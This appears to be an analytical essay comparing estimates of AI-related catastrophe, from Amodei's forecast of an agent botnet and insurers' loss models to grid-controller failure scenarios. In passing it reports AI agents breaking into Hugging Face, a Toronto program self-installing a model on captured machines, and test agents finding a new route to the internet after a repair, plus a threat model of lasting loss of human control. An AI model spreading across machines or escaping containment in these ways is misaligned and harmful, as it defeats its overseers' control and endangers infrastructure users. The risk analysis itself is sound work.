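The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did little lasting damage. Two months later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used the case to forecast a far larger disaster. Insurers' and academics' estimates of what failures of connected systems could cost range from about $100 million to $16 trillion. A few researchers have asked whether such a failure could end civilisation.

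### A botnet across the internet

A botnet is a group of devices that someone controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expects it to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

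Amodei accepts that the Hugging Face intrusion hurt nobody and cost little. He argues that more capable agents with the same tendency to misbehave could have caused a catastrophe, and that AI is improving fast enough for such agents to exist soon. He forecasts what agents could do between March and September 2027, not what they will do, and calls the forecast a "worry" without giving a probability.

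In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) notes that the CEO, Dario Amodei, gave few specifics, and reports how security specialists reacted. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it is made up of many different networks and technologies. She also asks what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel calls a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complains that Amodei has not explained how one would come about. But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thinks swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. All three work for security companies, so a commercial interest in selling protection doesn't explain why they disagree.

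Dhamani and Madduluri are partly answering different questions. Controlling most of the world's machines would be far harder than disrupting most of its online services. Past botnets give some idea of the difference. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers, according to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). An earlier botnet, Mirai, infected over 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and later peaked at more than 600,000. These are tiny shares of the billions of devices online, yet when attackers used Mirai in October 2016 against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large services for hours.

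Damage in the "hundreds of billions" of dollars would still require something much worse than any failure so far. The CrowdStrike update cost the largest American companies an estimated $5.4 billion, and even $200 billion would be about 37 times as much. A botnet that kept reinfecting repaired machines could get closer to that total by lasting for weeks, which is presumably why Amodei specifies a persistent one.

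Cost might also limit a swarm. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that ordinary botnets cost little to run, while AI agents need a model and a lot of computing power. A commercial model's supplier can cut the agents off, and someone has to pay for the computers that run an open-weight model. The Toronto experiment weakens this argument, because its program could usually set up its own model on a captured machine. But the machine needed a graphics processor, which a hijacked camera or router does not have. A swarm might get around this by using a few powerful captured machines to direct many simple ones. Nobody has shown how far such a swarm could grow against active defenders.

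In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. This is reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to test. If no such botnet appears by September 2027, Amodei could credit better safeguards, and his critics could say it was never likely.

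The November 2026 outages do not test the forecast either, although they revived interest in it. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security Secretary, said an unnamed contact believed superintelligence might be responsible. Mullin also said he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. The technical findings point to ordinary faults, and the contact's second-hand opinion adds nothing to them.

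### A cyberattack on payments

Insurers have more practice at estimating the financial loss from a scenario. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model a cyberattack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world. They measured the loss as reduced economic output over five years and gave each of three severities a probability. Lloyd's announcement gives the losses for the mildest and worst cases. The loss for the middle case and the values in the last column are calculated from the announcement's other figures.

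| Severity | Probability | Global loss over five years | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion | About $73 billion |
| Severe | 0.50% | About $9–10 trillion | About $48 billion |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion | About $19 billion |
| Any of the three | 3.94% | $3.5 trillion on average | $140 billion |

The headline $3.5 trillion figure is an average over cases in which the attack happens. The mildest version makes up 84% of those cases and costs $2.2 trillion. The extreme version makes up 3% of them but 14% of the expected loss, as is typical of a heavy-tailed distribution.

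Lloyd's gives two inconsistent probabilities for a major attack: 3.32% in the next five years, and "1 in 30-year". The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* repeats the inconsistency. A 3.32% chance over five years means about one attack in 150 years. A one-in-30-year attack would have about a 16% chance of happening in five years, which would make the expected loss nearly five times as large.

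Even the extreme case would be a recession, not the end of civilisation. World output was a little over $100 trillion in 2023, so the $16 trillion loss is about 3% of five years' output. The loss would also be uneven, with the United States bearing $1.1 trillion of the $3.5 trillion average.

The scenario does not involve AI, but it is relevant because it estimates how much money would be lost if a service shared by a large part of the economy failed. Users of the accompanying tool can compare 107 countries and the three severities, which helps to show who would lose most. The comparisons do not show how much smaller the loss would be if banks had a second payments system ready.

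### Insurers' estimates for AI

Insurers have so far linked only small losses to AI. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes a study by the insurer Allianz Commercial, which expects the AI cases it is tracking to cost the industry around $100 million. These cases include accidents involving allegedly defective vehicle safety systems and shareholders' claims that executives misled them about AI. AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data, but it rose from tenth to second in Allianz's 2026 survey of business risks.

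Allianz argues that insurance claims understate the exposure, partly because insurers record some AI losses as cyber incidents or faulty products. It also counts "AI-dependency" losses, in which something else causes the initial failure but a company's reliance on AI, without an adequate fallback, makes the failure longer or more expensive. For example, a flood might shut down a warehouse for a day, and the warehouse might stay shut for another week because too few staff can plan deliveries without AI, even though no AI system malfunctioned.

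A report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, gives a much larger figure. It estimates the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at about $100 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Reactions to the catastrophe could raise the total to trillions if insurers withdrew cover, businesses slowed their adoption of AI and investors moved their money elsewhere. Some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance.

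The $100 billion is a thousand times Allianz's figure, but the two are compatible because Allianz is adding up known cases and AIUC is imagining one that has not happened. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports an explanation of the difference from Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but cannot price a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. If 10,000 companies each claimed $10 million for the same fault, the total would be $100 billion, even though a large insurer could absorb any one of the claims.

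Insurance normally works because most customers do not have a fire in the same week. A shared AI model removes that protection because one fault can affect many customers at once, as with the hundred waterworks that share one supplier. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms by which AI could cause losses to accumulate across different types of insurance. Several insurers have asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from standard liability policies. This is evidence that they take the danger seriously, but it does not show that they know how large it is.

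### Slow harm to the environment

Schön and colleagues (2025) assess harm that might never appear as a single event. They distinguish the conditions that shape AI, such as concentrated power and weak regulation, from the mechanisms that amplify harm and from the resulting damage. One mechanism is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more use. If AI cut the cost of extracting oil from a field by a tenth, for instance, the owner might extract more, and the extra emissions could exceed any emissions the efficiency saved.

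Of the six interviewees, two spoke about farming and biodiversity, two about oil and gas, and two about waste. Schön and colleagues sorted the answers into categories from a framework they had already drawn up from the literature. They present the interviews as illustrations, not as primary evidence. This is appropriate because six people answering questions built around a framework are unlikely to show that it is wrong.

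The assessment gives no total to compare with the insurers' figures. It forecasts that AI's harm to the environment will grow disproportionately, and perhaps irreversibly, as the technology becomes embedded in infrastructure. If this is correct, a method that counts only dated incidents with identifiable claimants will miss much of the damage.

### How the estimates treat integration

| Estimate | Who made it | What it assumes about integration |
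|---|---|---|
| Internet botnet (Amodei) | The head of one AI company, reasoning from one incident | Agents can reach machines across the internet |
| Payments attack (Lloyd’s) | An insurance market and university modellers | Much of the world economy depends on one payments system |
| AI catastrophe (AIUC, in PYMNTS) | An AI insurance company, with researchers from two AI developers | AI agents act with growing autonomy |
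| Tracked claims (Allianz, in IT-Online) | An insurer, from its own cases | Today's level of use, with shared models and clouds as a future danger |
| Environmental harm (Schön and colleagues) | Three researchers and six interviewees | Integration is the main source of the harm |

None of these figures is paired with an estimate for the same disaster in a less integrated world. Each large scenario assumes high integration, so the estimates cannot show how much of the loss integration causes. The Lloyd's and Cambridge model comes closest to allowing that comparison, because it already calculates losses at three severities and could presumably be run again with half the banks on a different system.

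The people consulted were also few, and many had something to sell. The specialists Sabin quotes are those a journalist chose to ask, so the number on each side is not evidence of how security experts in general are divided. A more careful survey would ask a broad group to answer separately and to give ranges instead of single figures. It would also include some questions whose answers will soon be known, so that readers could see whose judgement to trust.

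### From a large disaster to a global catastrophe

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger use "global catastrophe" to mean human extinction or the end of civilisation, and argue that AI would not need general intelligence to cause one. A computer virus with a narrow skill, such as finding weaknesses in software, might spread through many kinds of connected machines.

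In their account, the harm depends on how many machines the virus affects and how powerful those machines are. Hijacking a million light bulbs would be a nuisance, but hijacking a handful of nuclear weapons controls could cause a catastrophe. They accepted that few computer systems of the time could directly harm people, but expected automation to create many more, so the same virus would be more dangerous the later it appeared. They suggested that an attack affecting billions of largely autonomous robots might cause human extinction.

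The Toronto program adapted to different operating systems much as Turchin and Denkenberger had predicted eight years before Guan and colleagues tested it. But a disaster would take more than spreading, and Turchin and Denkenberger say little about why people would fail to switch the machines off, repair them or survive elsewhere. They set out to list possible dangers, found several dozen, and left the probabilities to later work, so their list is useful for deciding what to study but is not evidence of how likely any of the dangers is.

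Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, concentrate on those missing steps. For a catastrophe that begins with an acute failure, they describe this sequence:

1. An AI system, or someone using one, starts a hazardous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
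6. People cannot preserve or restore what they need to recover.
7. The outcome is permanent: extinction, a collapse that civilisation cannot reverse, or a lasting loss of human control over the future.

They insist that each step needs its own evidence, because proof that agents can spread through a network doesn't show whether people could rebuild afterwards. They point out that human populations live far apart and in different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. They give no probability for the whole sequence.

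If intervention and recovery each fail in 10% of large disasters, and their failures are independent, both would fail in only 1%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the failures may not be independent, because the same institutions and infrastructure can support both. Rescue plans, like machines, can then fail from a common cause. Suppose that the telephone and data networks go down in 8% of disasters, and that neither intervention nor recovery can succeed without them. Each could still fail 10% of the time overall, but both would fail together in about 8% of disasters instead of 1%.

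Permanent loss of control could begin without a disaster, if people gradually handed over important decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki think delegation alone is weak evidence of such a loss, since people may keep the right to overrule or replace the systems they use. This kind of dependence is harder to measure than the share of a function lost in an outage, because people only find out whether they can recover control by trying.

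### Redundancy, variety and repair

The case against a global catastrophe rests on the same features that have limited smaller failures. Power grids break into islands, and some islands keep running. Many computers kept working in July 2024 because they used different security software. Engineers eventually restored every system in the large outages described earlier. A failure would become a worldwide catastrophe only if spare equipment, local differences and repair crews could not contain it in most places for a long time.

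This argument is strong for a single accidental fault, which does not change when people respond to it. It is weaker for agents that adapt, like the Toronto program or the agents in OpenAI's test that found a new route to the internet after a repair. There may also be less variety than there seems to be, because models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) compare AI with five other global hazards in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report by the policy research organisation RAND for the US government. They call the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and find little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of it. For supervolcanoes, by contrast, they can use the geological record to estimate that a very large eruption happens about once every 15,000 years. They still think AI could destabilise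 critical infrastructure and make other dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics.

Their recommendations include human oversight in high-risk uses and the ability to modify or roll back an AI system that causes harm, both of which support the case for repair. But they consider planning for response and recovery after an AI catastrophe "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. That seems too pessimistic, since a city can store water and practise running its pumps by hand without knowing whether a storm, a cyberattack or an AI controller will cause the next power cut.

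Even if there is no good evidence that a catastrophe is likely, this uncertainty is not a reason for optimism, because there is also no good evidence that redundancy would prevent one.

### A faulty controller shared by many grid operators

Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao (2025), in *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters*, found no widely publicised case of a disaster caused by AI. One of their hypothetical examples is an AI system that malfunctions while controlling a power plant. A larger version of this example can show where evidence for a global catastrophe is lacking. In this version, many grid operators buy the same AI controller, which can switch power lines without approval, and an update contains a fault.

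| Step | Evidence for it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Many operators give one product this authority | Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gain authority over infrastructure, but nobody has counted such operators | Weak |
| The fault affects many of them together | CrowdStrike's update, Microsoft's hidden defect and the matching settings in Virginia's data centres | Strong for ordinary software |
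| Power fails before staff can step in | The blackouts of 2003 and 2011 spread within minutes | Strong once major lines are lost |
| Staff cannot restore power for weeks | Endoscopists did worse without AI after getting used to it, but grid staff have recovered from large blackouts within days | Weak |
| Societies around the world cannot recover | No comparable case | Very weak |

The fault might not appear everywhere at once, because each operator's controller would receive different readings. A staged release might also catch it at the first few sites. Distance would give less protection than it does against a cascade. The limited links between North America's several main grids would stop most cascades, but a faulty update could reach all of the grids because it does not spread through power lines.

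Restoring power would depend on whether staff could disconnect the controller and work by hand, and on the extent of physical damage. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace, though protective equipment that works without AI should disconnect most of them before they are damaged.

Nobody has estimated this disaster at different levels of integration, so the next table illustrates it with invented numbers. Each operator serves 5 million people, all of whom lose power. The last column applies the death rate from New York City's 2003 blackout, which lasted roughly one day and caused about 90 extra deaths among 8 million people.

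| Operators using the controller | Time without power | Person-days without power | Deaths at New York's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 day | 20 million | About 200 |
| 4 | 14 days | 280 million | About 3,000 |
| 40 | 1 day | 200 million | About 2,000 |
| 40 | 14 days | 2.8 billion | About 30,000 |

In this example, practising manual control reduces the harm slightly more than limiting the product to four operators does, and doing both reduces it 140-fold. The death rates used for long blackouts are probably much too low. Many hospital generators have only a few days' fuel, and water, food and medicine become harder to get every day, so the second week would be far deadlier than the first.

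Even if the rate were a hundred times higher, the worst row would mean about 3 million deaths among 200 million people. That would be one of the worst disasters in modern history, but most people in the affected area would survive, and the rest of the world would still have power and could send help. To end civilisation, the failure would have to reach most countries, last for months and prevent people from repairing the grid or finding other ways to live. A shared fault in a controller could explain simultaneous power cuts in many places, but not why people could never restore power.
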